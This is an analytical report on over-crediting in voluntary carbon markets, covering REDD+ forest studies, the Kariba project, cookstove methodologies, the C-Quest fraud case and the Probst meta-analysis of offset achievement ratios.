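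Verra has often cited the 47% in its defence. Mandy Rambharos, who succeeded Antonioli, did so in *There's more than meets the eye in the climate fight* (2024), where she called the 94% claim "widely debunked". But the 47% is a reduction in deforestation, while the 94% is the share of credits that represent no reduction. The invented project cut deforestation by 40%, yet 88% of its credits represented no avoided loss, because its baseline was four times the loss in the comparison forest. In the Cambridge study, forests inside the projects lost about 0.2% of their area a year and the matched pixels about 0.4%. A project with those rates has halved its deforestation, but if its baseline was 2% a year, eight out of nine of its credits represent no avoided loss.

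### The critics' case

Verra's senior staff reviewed all three studies and called both of West's "patently unreliable". They objected that the synthetic controls relied on simple physical features and ignored what drives clearing locally, such as the type of forest, farming practices and access to markets. They also thought the comparison areas faced too little risk of deforestation. West and colleagues had chosen areas whose past losses resembled those in a 10-kilometre belt around the project, and since a REDD+ project must be fully forested when it starts, losses around it are likely to be low. Verra argued that developers pick forests that are about to come under threat. It also thought that one to nine comparison areas per project were too few and that the satellite data were too crude.

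It rated the pixel matching more highly, as "moderately reliable". Both teams had studied the same 12 Brazilian projects. Guizar-Coutiño's team found less deforestation at 92% of them, while West's found less at a third. Verra complained that the journalists never published their calculation, and that they got the 406% figure by comparing the Cambridge estimates with what developers predicted before the projects began. It added that the results verifiers later confirm usually fall short of those predictions.

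That last point is correct but helps less than it seems to, because the verifier later confirms only the observed loss. The developer then subtracts that loss from a forecast made years earlier.

Mitchard, Carstairs and colleagues (2023) examined the data in more detail in *Serious errors impair an assessment of forest carbon projects* and asked for West's paper to be retracted or heavily revised. Several of them worked for Space Intelligence, a forest-mapping company, and one sat on an advisory group at Verra. These ties are a reason to read the rebuttal carefully, but much of it is arithmetic that anyone can check.

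They began with the satellite map. West and colleagues had counted cleared pixels in a global dataset whose makers advise against using it that way. Such a map misses some real clearing and also reports clearing that never happened. If both kinds of error are equally common inside and outside a project, then

measured gap = (detection rate − false alarm rate) × true gap

In wet tropical forest, the map detects 83% of clearing and has a false alarm rate of 0.2%, so it shows about 83% of the clearing a project prevented. In the drier parts of Africa, by one study's figures, it detects 19% of clearing and has a false alarm rate of 8%, so it shows only 11% of what a project prevented. Mitchard and colleagues suggest that the African projects West studied, which seemed to have prevented 16% of the deforestation in their baselines, might have prevented well over 100% of it.

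Dividing 16% by 0.11 gives about 145%, which would mean the projects prevented far more clearing than even their own developers had forecast. That is implausible, and more likely those error rates don't apply to these forests. The formula also only enlarges an existing difference in forest loss between a project and its comparison area, so it can't produce one where the project lost just as much forest. It does show that a poor map can hide a modest reduction in clearing.

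The criticism of the synthetic controls is more serious. For one project in Congolese rainforest, three of the four comparison areas were savanna woodland, and the fourth was more than 600 kilometres away. The whole project lay in a logging concession and was meant to stop the logging there, but the comparison areas were all outside logging concessions. Mitchard and colleagues then repeated the validation, which checks whether forest loss in a synthetic control matches forest loss in its project in the years just before the project starts. West and colleagues had accepted a gap of up to 0.5% of the project's area. But ten projects had lost less than 0.5% of their forest in total by then, so a control could be wrong by more than 100% and still pass. Of 30 sites, 24 failed at least one of two stricter tests.

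The results were also sensitive to small changes in method. When Mitchard and colleagues removed one filter from the search for comparison areas, seven sites switched between success and failure. One Colombian project went from 7,000 hectares less deforestation than its control to 2,500 hectares more. This makes it hard to put much trust in West's result for any single project.

The overall figure is more robust. Mitchard and colleagues found two errors in the 6% calculation. West and colleagues had divided by the credits that developers expected, about 89 million, when Verra had issued only about 65 million. They had also used too low a figure for the credits earned per hectare saved. Correcting both errors raises the share of real credits from 6.1% to 9.8%. Mitchard and colleagues stress that bad data and bad matches probably lowered the estimate further, but even with their correction,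 about nine in ten credits do not represent a real reduction in emissions.

### Replies, and the estimates in 2026

In the preprint, West and colleagues had anticipated the objection that developers choose forests that are about to come under threat. If they do, a forest that will become a project in a few years should be under the same threat, so the team compared running projects with future ones. The differences ranged from 0.06% less forest loss a year to 0.10% more, and none was statistically significant. Most of the other answers came three years later, in two papers by overlapping groups of researchers. Guizar-Coutiño is an author of both papers, and West of one.

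Swinfield and colleagues tested whether global satellite maps miss clearing that the developers' own maps would show. Across 36 project areas, a European Union map showed more clearing than the projects' certified reports, with a median loss of 0.26% a year compared with 0.17%. With a narrower definition of deforestation, the difference disappeared but didn't reverse. The test didn't cover the reference regions, where a discrepancy would matter just as much, because the certified documents don't report deforestation rates for them. It also used a different map from the one that Mitchard and colleagues had criticised, so it's a better defence of the pixel matching than of West's 2023 study.

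They also looked at where the baselines went wrong. Seventeen projects had published maps of their reference regions, which were on average less forested and easier to reach than the projects. For one project in Peru, the mean travel time was 13.8 hours in the reference region and 25.5 hours in the project. Remote forests tend to border on less remote ones, so this bias can arise unintentionally. The reference regions lost a median 0.69% of their forest a year, compared with 0.41% for well-matched control areas. With only 17 projects, that difference isn't statistically significant.

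A baseline that is 1.7 times too high inflates credits by more than 1.7 times, because the observed loss is subtracted from the baseline. This helps explain the much larger over-crediting that these researchers report. If the invented project had used a reference region that lost 1.7 times as much as the matched forest, it would have predicted about 850 hectares of loss and claimed 220,000 credits, nearly three times the real number. The forecasting model would account for the rest of the gap between 850 and 2,000 hectares, and Swinfield and colleagues blame unrealistic models as well as the choice of region.

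The second paper, *Unobserved confounders cannot explain over-crediting in avoided deforestation carbon projects* (2026), addresses the missing local drivers. Guizar-Coutiño, Nicholson and colleagues first checked developers' certified results rather than their early predictions, as Verra had said the journalists should have done. Across 23 projects, developers had claimed 123,099 hectares of avoided deforestation, 3.9 times the researchers' estimate of 31,822. Two projects accounted for about half of the claimed area, however, and five had claimed less than they achieved.

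They then asked how strong an unmeasured factor would have to be to close the gap. The strongest factor they could measure was travel time to the nearest town. They assumed an unmeasured factor with the same influence on both deforestation and the location of projects, and recalculated each estimate in the project's favour. Thirteen of the 23 projects had still claimed too much. That number fell to eight with a factor twice as strong, and to six with one three times as strong.

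So an unusual local threat could justify the claims of quite a few individual projects. It is a weak defence of the whole group, because nobody has named a driver that strong. Remoteness, the strongest known factor, also counts against Verra's argument, since conservation projects tend to be in remote places, where less forest is cleared.

Swinfield and colleagues combined six evaluations, including West's and their own, to produce the best estimates so far. Of 44 projects, 36 had less deforestation than their controls, 12 of them significantly less. The typical project had claimed about four times the reduction it achieved. The ratio was higher for all the credits together, at 10.7 (95% interval 5.4 to 26.5), because some of the largest claims were also among the most inflated. About 9% of the claimed hectares of avoided deforestation were therefore real, close to the 9.8% that Mitchard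 and colleagues got by correcting West's calculations.

Guizar-Coutiño's total of 3.9 corresponds to 26%, about the same as Probst and colleagues' pooled 25% for avoided deforestation. His sample is narrower, covering the first five years of projects in moist forest, nearly all in the Americas, and only where the researchers could find good matches. So early REDD+ projects prevented somewhere between a tenth and a quarter of the deforestation they claimed to prevent, depending on the sample. These ratios are based on hectares, so any exaggeration of the carbon per hectare would add to the over-crediting.

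### Kariba

The Kariba project in northern Zimbabwe covers a forest about three times the size of Luxembourg. Carbon Green Investments started it in 2011 with South Pole, a Swiss firm that handled the carbon accounting and sold many of the credits. An early filing forecast that the project would prevent 52 million tonnes of emissions, and a later one forecast 197 million. South Pole told SourceMaterial that it had first adapted Verra's model to make it more cautious, but that Verra objected and ordered a new calculation. Verra declined to comment on this.

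The project used VM0009, the methodology with no defined requirement for how closely the reference region must resemble the project. As a correction, VM0009 required the developer to periodically compare the forecast with what had happened in the reference region. If the forecast was too high, the project would receive fewer credits in later periods until it had made up the difference. Buyers could meanwhile use the excess credits against their own emissions.

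Verifiers approved 41,955,689 tonnes for the ten years to June 2021. Verra issued 26.8 million of these as credits that the developer could sell, put 5 million into the common reserve, and had not yet issued the other 10.1 million. NewsDay's *Kariba carbon credits dispute escalates* reports that the project had passed five rounds of checks. Sylvera says its own analysis in 2021 had already found the forecast deforestation overstated by 75–90% and the carbon stock by about a third (*Verra's Kariba REDD+ Decision and Market Impact Analysis*, 2025).

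Verra suspended the project in October 2023, after an article in the *New Yorker* made serious allegations about how its owners ran it. Carbon Green Investments then withdrew it from the registry. In September 2025 Verra announced that the reference region had lost much less forest than forecast and that 15,220,520 of the credits it had issued, or 57%, were excess. Buyers had already retired 10.3 million of those.

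An opinion piece, illuminem's *Kariba, a deliberately manufactured 'scandal'*, draws the opposite lesson from the same review. It argues that even after the correction, the project had prevented 13.6 million tonnes of emissions by mid-2021, and that if it had stayed with Verra, it would have received no new credits until it had made up for the excess credits. Both points are fair, but the 13.6 million figure assumes that the reference region was a good stand-in for the project, which VM0009 never required. If the region was easier to reach than the project, as reference regions usually were, the true figure is lower.

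The correction also works only if the project stays in Verra's program. Badgley, Allen and Chay (2025), in *Verra doesn’t have a good solution for excess crediting*, point out that a developer who learns of a large excess faces years of costs without new credits to sell, and may do better by leaving. Verra has asked Carbon Green Investments to buy and cancel replacements for the excess credits. Badgley and colleagues estimate that replacing only the retired ones would cost about $37 million, and they doubt that the company will pay. Verra had less than $24 million in net assets. It cancelled the project's 5 million reserve credits and removed the 10.1 million it had not issued. It also invited holders of unused excess credits to give them up, and South Pole asked Verra to cancel 2.5 million. The retired credits remain valid.

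Verra ended its review in June 2026 by addressing the other allegations, which concerned trophy hunting, revenue sharing with local communities and the project's finances. It had asked the project's own verifiers to re-examine their original audits. They found no evidence that the project had broken Verra's rules, but Verra cautioned that they could review only the evidence they had at the time of those audits, because the developer's withdrawal kept them from collecting more. South Pole's *Response to Verra’s final update on its Section 6 review* (2026) maintains that the firm applied VM0009 correctly throughout. If it did, a verifier who checked the carbon accounts against the methodology would have found nothing wrong.

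## Cookstove credits, inflated parameters and the 2024 fraud charges

The best estimates suggest that cookstove credits are about as inflated as forest credits, although they should be harder to inflate. A forest project's claim depends mainly on one forecast, while a cookstove project's claim is the product of several numbers, such as how many stoves are working and how much wood each one saves. A visitor to the kitchens could check most of these numbers.

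Roughly 2.4 billion people cook with solid fuels or kerosene, many of them over open fires. Project developers supply stoves that burn less wood and claim carbon credits for the reduced emissions. By May 2023 such projects had earned about 79 million credits on the voluntary market, according to Gill-Wiehl, Kammen and Haya's *Pervasive over-crediting from cookstove offset methodologies* (2024).

### The formula

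Methodologies differ in the details, but leaving out leakage, which is often a flat 5% deduction, the sum is roughly:

credits = stoves in use × share of days used × fuel saved per stove × share of wood that is not regrown × emission factor

The developer knows how many stoves it handed out, but some break and some households never install theirs. To estimate how many are in use, its staff survey a sample of households and extrapolate.

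The share of days on which a stove is used accounts for people who own a working stove but still cook on the old fire, or use both at once, known as stacking. Researchers usually count meals instead of days. Developers mostly ask households how often they use the stove, though a few install meters or use fuel sales records.

Fuel saved is the wood a stove saves in a year if the household cooks only on it. Staff can measure this with a kitchen performance test, weighing the fuel a family burns over several days, or calculate it from the efficiencies of the open fire and the new stove. A family of five burns 2.5 tonnes of firewood a year on an open fire, assuming half a tonne per person, a common default. If the fire delivers 10% of the wood's energy to the pot and the new stove 25%, the same cooking takes 1 tonne, so the stove saves 1.5 tonnes. If the fire delivers 15%, the new stove needs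 1.5 tonnes and saves only 1. The CDM's default for open fires used to be 10%, and in 2022 its Methodologies Panel recommended 15%.

Wood that grows back reabsorbs the carbon dioxide released by burning, so a project should earn carbon dioxide credits only for the share of wood that people harvest faster than it regrows. Specialists call this share the fraction of non-renewable biomass. It can't be measured by observing kitchens, so developers use a default value or calculate it with a CDM tool, while researchers model harvest and regrowth across whole landscapes.

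The emission factor converts a tonne of fuel into tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, and comes from published tables. (Methane from the fire counts whether or not the wood regrows, which the simple product ignores.)

An invented project hands out 20,000 stoves. Four of its five parameters are 1.5 times too high:

| Parameter | True value | Claimed value |
|---|---|---|
| Stoves in use | 12,000 | 18,000 |
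| Share of days used | 60% | 90% |
| Wood saved per stove, tonnes a year | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Share of wood not regrown | 40% | 60% |
| Emission factor, tonnes per tonne of wood | 1.75 | 1.75 |
| Credits | 5,040 | 25,515 |

Four errors of 50% each make the claim about five times too high (1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 5.06), though no single figure looks absurd. A verifier who found one of the errors and made the developer correct it would still approve about 3.4 times the correct number of credits.

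### Recalculating 51 projects

Gill-Wiehl, Kammen and Haya, all at the University of California, Berkeley, recalculated the credits of 51 projects in 25 countries, which account for 40% of the credits issued on the voluntary market under the main cookstove methodologies. They took the largest projects in the 15 countries with the most credits and added ten smaller ones at random. They kept a project only if they could reproduce its credits exactly from the public documents. Then they replaced the projects' parameters with values from published research. For uncertain parameters, they drew values at random from a plausible range 10,000 times.

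The projects had received 26.7 million credits, but Gill-Wiehl and colleagues estimate that they reduced emissions by 2.9 million tonnes. That is 9.2 credits for every tonne (95% interval 7.0 to 11.5). The ratio averaged 27.6 across projects, which is higher because a simple average gives a small project with an extreme claim as much weight as a large one.

The results varied greatly by methodology. In the table, AMS-II-G and AMS-I-E are CDM methodologies that voluntary projects also use, and the others belong to Gold Standard.

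| Methodology and new stove | How the project developer tracks use | Times over-credited (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| AMS-II-G, firewood | Short surveys | 23.5 (0–49.3) |
| AMS-II-G, charcoal | Short surveys | 21.0 (12.7–29.4) |
| Simplified, firewood | Short surveys | 19.8 (2.5–37.2) |
| TPDDTEC, firewood | Fuel weighed in sampled homes, plus surveys | 8.9 (0–26.9) |
| TPDDTEC, charcoal | Same | 8.6 (4.5–12.8) |
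| TPDDTEC, bottled gas | Same | 5.9 (0–16.3) |
| AMS-I-E, ethanol | Surveys, sometimes with fuel weighed | 5.4 (3.2–7.6) |
| Metered, wood pellets | Meters or fuel sales in every home | 1.5 (0.6–2.4) |

The default survey in AMS-II-G asks households whether they used the new stove in the last week or month. If they say yes, the developer can claim credits as though they had used it all the time for one to two years, with a discount if they say they also use the old stove. The surveyor works for the company that supplied the stove, and people tend to give the answer they think a visitor wants. Earlier research found that this bias can double reported use.

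The projects reported that 86% of their stoves were in use, that households cooked 98% of meals on them, and that they used the old stove for only 2%. In independent field studies of similar projects, the averages were 58%, 52% and 68%. (The last two add up to more than 100% because a household can use both stoves for one meal.)

Weighing the fuel is better, since it includes all the fuel the household burns on either stove. But families behave differently when project staff are in the kitchen. In one experiment with hidden sensors, this effect could account for up to 53% of the apparent use of the new stove. The tests also take place only every two years, while cooking habits change with the seasons. A meter avoids most of these problems because it runs all year in every home and doesn't depend on people's memory or their wish to please project staff.

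However, the figure of 1.5 for metered projects comes from only three projects. None had yet earned credits, so the team had to use the projects' forecasts of how many stoves people would adopt. The team also accepted the metered figures for stove use without correction. It's fair to conclude that meters remove the errors that surveys introduce, but these three projects can't show how well metered projects perform in practice.

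To find out which parameters mattered most, Gill-Wiehl and colleagues also corrected them one at a time:

| Parameter corrected alone | Times over-credited |
|---|---|
| Share of wood not regrown | 1.7 |
| Wood needed to make a tonne of charcoal | 1.5 |
| Fuel consumption | 1.4 |
| Stoves in use | 1.4 |
| Meals cooked on the new stove | 1.4 |
| Continued use of the old stove | 1.1 |
| Extra cooking because the new stove is cheaper to run | 1.0 |
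| Emission factors | 0.6 |

The emission factors were too low, partly because the CDM's methodologies assume that households would otherwise have burned fossil fuels. This assumption was a way around an early agreement that barred credits for reduced deforestation.

These eight figures multiply to about 4.6, not 9.2, so their product understates the combined effect of the errors. One likely reason is that fuel saved is a difference between two amounts. If a project claims to save 10 tonnes and two separate errors account for 4 tonnes each, either error alone would make the claim 1.7 times the true saving, but together they make it five times the true saving.

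The study's main weakness is that it didn't measure how people used these particular stoves. It assumes they used them as households did in published field studies, and some developers' projects may have done better. But even without the three corrections for household behaviour, the number of credits would still be roughly two to four times too high, depending on how one combines the remaining errors. The study also made little or no correction for additionality and leakage, and correcting for them fully could raise its estimate of over-crediting.

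### The industry's reply and the share of wood that regrows

In *Excluding poorest is not the answer to over-crediting in the cookstoves sector*, Roth, Masera and colleagues welcomed the scrutiny on behalf of the Cleaner Cooking Coalition but objected to excluding the poorest households. Gill-Wiehl and colleagues want the carbon market to fund only stoves that the World Health Organization counts as clean, such as those that run on gas, ethanol or electricity. Only about 4% of cookstove projects distributed clean stoves exclusively. Families must keep buying fuel for these stoves, which is hard for those who now gather wood for free.

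A developer could keep supplying wood stoves and claim fewer credits for them, but would earn little from doing so. By the study's estimates, an improved wood stove under TPDDTEC prevents roughly 0.001 tonnes of emissions a day, or a little over a third of a tonne a year. A pellet stove prevents about seven times as much. At the 2025 average price of $6.10 a credit, the wood stove's credits would bring in about $2 a year. Accurate crediting would therefore remove most of the funding for wood stoves unless buyers paid far more per credit, as Gill-Wiehl and colleagues hope they will.

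There has been more agreement about how to estimate the share of wood that doesn't regrow. The projects' figures were on average three times those Bailis and colleagues published in 2015, and at worst 16 times. Bailis's model accounted for regrowth, terrain and land use within each country. A newer model, Modelling Fuelwood Sustainability Scenarios (MoFuSS), also tracks how a landscape changes over time. Few national values were available from it when Gill-Wiehl's team did their work, and they recommended that methodologies adopt it as results came in. RMI, a US clean-energy research organisation, now advises buyers to look for projects that use MoFuSS, either for their own calculation or to select a default value. Verra has released a new cookstove methodology, VM0050, with stricter measurement.

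### What C-Quest Capital admitted

All of this over-crediting could have happened without a project developer inventing any data. C-Quest Capital's case is different because the company has admitted falsifying data to get more credits.

Kenneth Newcombe founded C-Quest in 2008, and it became one of the world's largest developers of cookstove projects. In mid-2023 several employees raised concerns about discrepancies in the data. The concerns reached the board that December, and the company began an internal investigation. Newcombe stepped down as chief executive in February 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *Carbon Offset Pioneer Charged With $100 Million Fraud Scheme* (2024). In June C-Quest publicly disclosed alleged criminal misconduct by Newcombe, and Verra began reviewing its projects.

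On 2 October 2024 the company settled with two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), and admitted the facts in both orders. The SEC's *In the Matter of CQC Impact Investors LLC* (2024), which uses the company's legal name, describes three kinds of manipulation:

- C-Quest altered survey data on fuel use so that the new stoves appeared to save more wood.
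- In one project, its stoves failed to reach the minimum efficiency of 25%. The company changed the results to slightly above 25%, although the project should have earned no credits at all.
- It manipulated surveys to show that every stove was in operation. Its training materials told surveyors to visit extra households to make up for those where the stove was missing or broken, and staff screened some households in advance to make sure they were using it.

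C-Quest concluded that about six million of its credits, about 30% of the total, should not have been issued. According to the CFTC's order against the company (2024), C-Quest had helped create the methodology it used and had also reported false or misleading data for projects that distributed LED light bulbs. Staff called the falsification "managing" the data. C-Quest paid the CFTC a $1 million penalty, which the regulator had reduced because the company cooperated (CFTC, 2024). Prosecutors declined to charge the company, citing its disclosure, cooperation and agreement to cancel credits.

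Jason Steele, the former chief operating officer, pleaded guilty to three counts of conspiracy. He also admitted, in the CFTC's *In the Matter of Jason Steele* (2024), that he had intentionally taken part in giving false data to verifiers and the registry.

Verra later finished reviewing 22 of 26 C-Quest projects and cancelled 5,004,915 excess credits at the company's request. The other four projects were still under review. Two projects in Malawi accounted for two-thirds of the excess. Verra cut their combined total from 7.2 million tonnes to 3.9 million.

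### What prosecutors allege against Newcombe and Goswami

On the same day as the settlements, federal prosecutors in New York unsealed charges of wire fraud, commodities fraud and conspiracy against Newcombe and Tridip Goswami, who had run C-Quest's carbon accounting team. They also charged Newcombe with securities fraud. The company's admissions don't bind either man, and both are presumed innocent.

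In *U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges In Multi-Year Fraud Scheme* (2024), the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, alleges that in August 2021 C-Quest received survey data for two projects in Malawi and two in Zambia, showing about half the emission reductions the company had expected. Newcombe allegedly wrote, "This is a disaster for us", and after some discussion Goswami allegedly replied that their only option was to "revise" the results. According to the prosecutors, Newcombe, Goswami and Steele then agreed on altered numbers and had someone from outside the company fill in survey forms to match. The prosecutors also allege that employees rebuilt missing or broken stoves in the sampled households and then reported them as operational.

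The CFTC sued Newcombe separately. *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Kenneth Newcombe* (2024) alleges that in September 2022 he gave staff a target for the number of credits per household. According to the complaint, an employee told him that staff would have to alter the data to meet the target, they altered it, and he confirmed that the new result was high enough. The complaint also alleges that in November 2023 he signed a statement that the project's information was accurate, and that he was on the board of the registry that issued the credits.

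No court is known to have decided whether these allegations are true. A judge delayed the criminal trial in December 2024 because Newcombe was having treatment for cancer (Carbon Pulse, *Poor health of former CQC executive Newcombe delays US fraud trial*, 2024). In August 2025 the judge declined a government request to speed up the case (Quantum Commodity Intelligence, *Judge declines US govt. request to speed up C-Quest case*, 2025). The next conference was scheduled for 2026 (Quantum Commodity Intelligence, *Next Newcombe hearing set for 2026 due to former CEO's health*, 2025). As of August 2026, the Climate Litigation Database's entry for *United States v. Newcombe* listed nothing after the indictment, but it had left out the earlier delays and may also be missing more recent developments.

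### What a verifier could have seen

Sometimes the rules themselves inflate a claim. When the CDM's default efficiency for open fires was 10%, a developer who applied it correctly could claim 1.5 tonnes of saved wood when a better estimate was 1 tonne.

In other cases the rules offer a choice, and the developer takes the option that earns more. Better estimates of the share of wood that doesn't regrow had been public for eight years, and after the old defaults expired, projects could use a cautious default of 30%. Yet all the projects that Gill-Wiehl and colleagues studied used higher figures. Some projects kept records of fuel purchases but left them out of their calculations. A more cautious developer could have followed the same methodology and claimed far fewer credits.

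Reporting false data breaks the rules, whichever parameters the developer has chosen. C-Quest's surveys are an example. A surveyor may reasonably replace a family that isn't at home, but if the surveyor replaces a family because its stove is broken, the survey no longer measures how many stoves work.

| Source of inflation | Evidence in the documents | Evidence from visits to the developer's sample | Evidence from an independent survey |
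|---|---|---|---|
| A generous default, such as 10% efficiency for open fires | The approved value, correctly applied | None, unless the verifier also tests old fires | A smaller fuel saving, if surveyors weigh fuel in homes with and without the new stove |
| A high choice for the share of wood not regrown | A figure well above published estimates | None | None from households; a model of the landscape is needed |
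| Missing stoves reported as working | Consistent forms and nearly perfect results | Working stoves, if the developer screened the homes or made repairs | Missing and broken stoves, if surveyors choose the homes and arrive unannounced |

The high wood share was the easiest of these to spot, since a verifier could have checked it against published estimates without a site visit. But the methodology allowed the figure, so the verifier had no rule to cite against it.

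C-Quest's false data were harder to spot in the documents partly because legitimate surveys were so unreliable. Field studies find 58% of stoves in use, but the projects in Gill-Wiehl's sample reported 86% on average, along with almost no cooking on the old stoves. Because near-perfect results were common, a claim that every stove was working looked less suspicious than it should have. According to the SEC's order, C-Quest's accounting team compiled the data and sent them to the verifiers, who verified the data they received. Verra maintains that the problem was alleged fraud by the project developer and not simply a failure of the verifiers.

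A small independent sample would probably have exposed the false claims about working stoves. If only 60% of stoves work, the chance that ten randomly chosen homes all have a working stove is 0.6%. The verifier would have had to choose the homes from the full list of installations, because visits to homes that C-Quest had screened, or where it had just repaired the stove, would have confirmed the false figure.

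Such a survey would have done much less about the inflation that the rules allowed. Verra's reviews cut the credits for C-Quest's projects from 15.8 million to 10.8 million, so the original claims were about 1.5 times what the methodology permitted. Gill-Wiehl and colleagues estimated that the projects in their sample were over-credited 9.2 times. The two figures cover different projects, and C-Quest's methodology may have been stricter than the ones they studied. But Verra corrected the claims only to what its rules allowed, so the remaining 10.8 million credits may still be far too many.

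## Estimates of how many credits represent real reductions

Nobody can add hectares of forest to tonnes of firewood, so Probst and colleagues needed a common measure before they could compare over-crediting across project types. They use the offset achievement ratio, which divides a project's estimated real reductions by the credits it received:

offset achievement ratio = additionality × (baseline emissions − project emissions − leakage) ÷ credits issued

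Additionality here is a factor from 0 (not additional) to 1 (fully additional). The baseline is the researchers' estimate, not the project developer's. For the hypothetical forest project that received 680,000 credits for saving 80,000 tonnes, the ratio of tonnes saved to credits is 12%.

The calculation is simpler for chemical plants. The share of credits that represent real reductions is the amount of waste gas a plant would have made without credits, divided by the amount it made with them. While the Changshu Haike plant couldn't earn credits, it made 1.1 tonnes of the waste gas HFC-23 per 100 tonnes of HCFC-22. If it made 1.64 tonnes, its cap, the rest of the time, the share is 1.1 ÷ 1.64, or 67%.

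When Probst and colleagues average several projects, they weight each one by the number of credits it received. Suppose a second, small forest project received 20,000 credits, of which 18,000 represented real reductions. Its ratio is 90%, and the simple average of the two projects is 51%. Together, the projects received 700,000 credits for 98,000 tonnes of real reductions, so the weighted ratio is 14%.

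### From 64,993 records to ten studies

The literature search returned 64,993 records, or 46,108 without duplicates. A machine-learning tool ranked these by probable relevance, and two researchers read the titles and abstracts of the top 4,611. They read 150 papers in full and rejected 97, including 56 for lacking a credible comparison for the project. A credible comparison could be similar land or households outside the project, the same factory before it earned credits, or published values for a parameter. The team found another 12 papers by hand, bringing the total to 65.

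Only 14 of the 65 studies evaluate projects that received credits. The other 51 cover similar activities that never earned credits, such as stoves that researchers handed out in a trial. Probst and colleagues use those 51 only to help interpret the results. Four of the 14 didn't fit the calculation, so the overall figure comes from ten studies.

The total of 2,346 projects also overstates the breadth of the evidence. Of these, 1,966 are wind farms in China and India, and the total counts a project twice if two studies evaluated it.

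| Project type | Offset achievement ratio | Evidence behind the ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Wind power, China | 0% (no significant effect) | One thesis chapter, covering 1,494 CDM projects |
| Improved forest management, US | 0% (no significant effect) | Two studies of 106 projects under California's rules |
| Cookstoves | 10.8% | Two studies of 52 projects |
| SF6 destruction | 16.4% | Two Russian projects |
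| Avoided deforestation | 24.7% | Three studies of 48 projects |
| HFC-23 destruction | 68.3% | Two CDM plants and two Russian factories |

Probst and colleagues applied these ratios to 972 million credits, 19% of all credits issued by the main international and independent programmes. They estimate that 812 million of them don't represent real reductions. That leaves 160 million, or 16.5%, slightly more than the "less than 16%" in their abstract.

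For forests and cookstoves, the team applied the ratio to every credit issued under the methodologies that the studies covered, including credits from projects nobody had evaluated. They justify this by saying that the studies cover a representative sample. The abstract's description of these as credits issued to "the investigated projects" is therefore not quite accurate.

### What the zeros and the weights do to the total

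A study can fail to find a significant effect because there was none, or because the data were too noisy to detect a modest one. Probst and colleagues enter 0% in both cases, so it matters how the studies behind the two zeros reached their results.

Chan and Huenteler compared Chinese wind farms with and without CDM support. If credits made otherwise unprofitable wind farms possible, the supported ones should look like worse investments when credit income is excluded. Chan and Huenteler found no significant evidence of this. A ratio near zero is plausible, because wind farms usually earn far more from electricity than from credits, but the test is indirect. Raphael Calel and colleagues applied a stricter test to 472 CDM wind farms in India. They found that about half clearly didn't need the credits, but couldn't settle the question for the rest. Their study is one of the four that Probst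 and colleagues left out of the calculation, because it gives no central estimate.

Improved forest management means logging less, or differently, so that a forest holds more carbon. California's rules often set the baseline at the average carbon per hectare for that type of forest in the region. If the average is 100 tonnes and an owner who rarely logs already has 130, the owner can earn credits for 30 tonnes per hectare without changing anything. Stapp and colleagues found that enrolled land had been logged less than average for decades. After enrolment, timber investment firms logged less and other owners logged more, so the net effect was roughly zero, although some of the projects probably did reduce emissions.

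The total also depends on how many credits of each type are in the pool. Chemical plants account for 22% of all credits issued, or about 1.1 billion. Yet the pool can't contain more than about 234 million HFC-23 credits, because 68% of any larger number would exceed the 160 million tonnes of real reductions from all six types. Many of the other chemical credits came from plants that destroy nitrous oxide, so it's unclear how many HFC-23 credits are missing. Adding missing HFC-23 credits would raise the average. The table shows the total under three assumptions.

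| Assumption | Share of credits that are real |
|---|---|
| As published | 16.5% |
| Each of the six project types counts equally | 20% |
| Wind power and improved forest management supply half the pool, and a quarter of their credits are real | 29% |
| The pool contains another 200 million HFC-23 credits | 25% |

Other corrections would lower the total. Bomfim and colleagues checked 12 forest projects and found that developers' figures for carbon per hectare were 23–30% above those in the scientific literature. If that holds for forest projects generally, their ratio of real reductions to credits falls from 24.7% to 19 or 20%. Holm and colleagues calculated that 57 forestry projects had received 26.5% more credits than they would have with enough set aside for fires and other losses. Probst and colleagues made neither correction, and few of the studies they used account for leakage.

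The forest ratio combines differing estimates from two research teams. West's two studies give 8.2% and Guizar-Coutiño's gives 42%. For the 26 projects that both teams covered, the figures are much closer, at 10.5% and 18.5%, so much of the gap comes from the choice of projects. But the correlation between the two sets of estimates is only 0.4, so the ratio for any single project is unreliable.

According to the University of Cambridge's *Carbon credits have enabled vital protection of tropical forests*, nine projects that issued many credits account for much of the over-crediting in Swinfield and colleagues' synthesis of forest projects. This makes over-crediting in the synthesis much worse for all the credits together than for the typical project.

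### Are more than 80% of all credits worthless?

Carbon Market Watch's *Cooking the climate books* (2024) reported the result as a finding that over 80% of the credits had a much lower climate impact than claimed. This treats an average as a count of bad credits. If a project's ratio of real reductions to credits is 25%, a buyer of any 100 of its credits gets about 25 tonnes of reductions, and nobody can identify which 25 credits are real.

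The more serious mistake is to apply the figure to all credits. The 812 million unreal credits in the pool are about 16% of the 5.2 billion issued, so if every credit outside the pool were real, 84% of all credits would be real. That is far too optimistic, but the study's data don't rule it out. Probst and colleagues call 812 million a lower bound because there are surely more unreal credits elsewhere. That is reasonable for the number of unreal credits, but their percentage among all credits could be higher or lower than in the pool.

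Of the 21 project types the team searched for, 15 had no eligible study of credited projects. These include hydropower, solar power, tree planting, landfill gas and nitrous oxide. Industrial manufacturing, which covers projects such as capturing methane from mines, supplied 24% of all credits, but the team found no eligible study of it.

Some of these types may do better than the average. Probst and colleagues think the newest CDM methodology for nitrous oxide from nitric acid plants probably awards too few credits, although the older ones risked awarding too many. Large hydropower and solar plants probably resemble wind farms, since they need a lot of capital up front and earn most of their income from electricity.

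Project-level ratios also miss effects that spread through markets. *General Equilibrium Effects of Carbon Offsets* (Globus-Harris and Karney, 2026) models an economy in which offset payments change prices and output elsewhere. In this model, offsets are over-credited under many of the assumptions tested and under-credited under some.

### Who did the pooling

For each of the four project types with a ratio above zero, someone on Probst's team who ran the analysis had also written some of the studies it pooled. Thales West, who led two of the three forest studies, was responsible for avoided deforestation. Lambert Schneider, who co-wrote both chemical studies, was responsible for chemical processes. Barbara Haya and Annelise Gill-Wiehl, who co-wrote the main cookstove study, were responsible for cookstoves. The only competing interest the team declared was Schneider's seat on the CDM's Executive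 Board.

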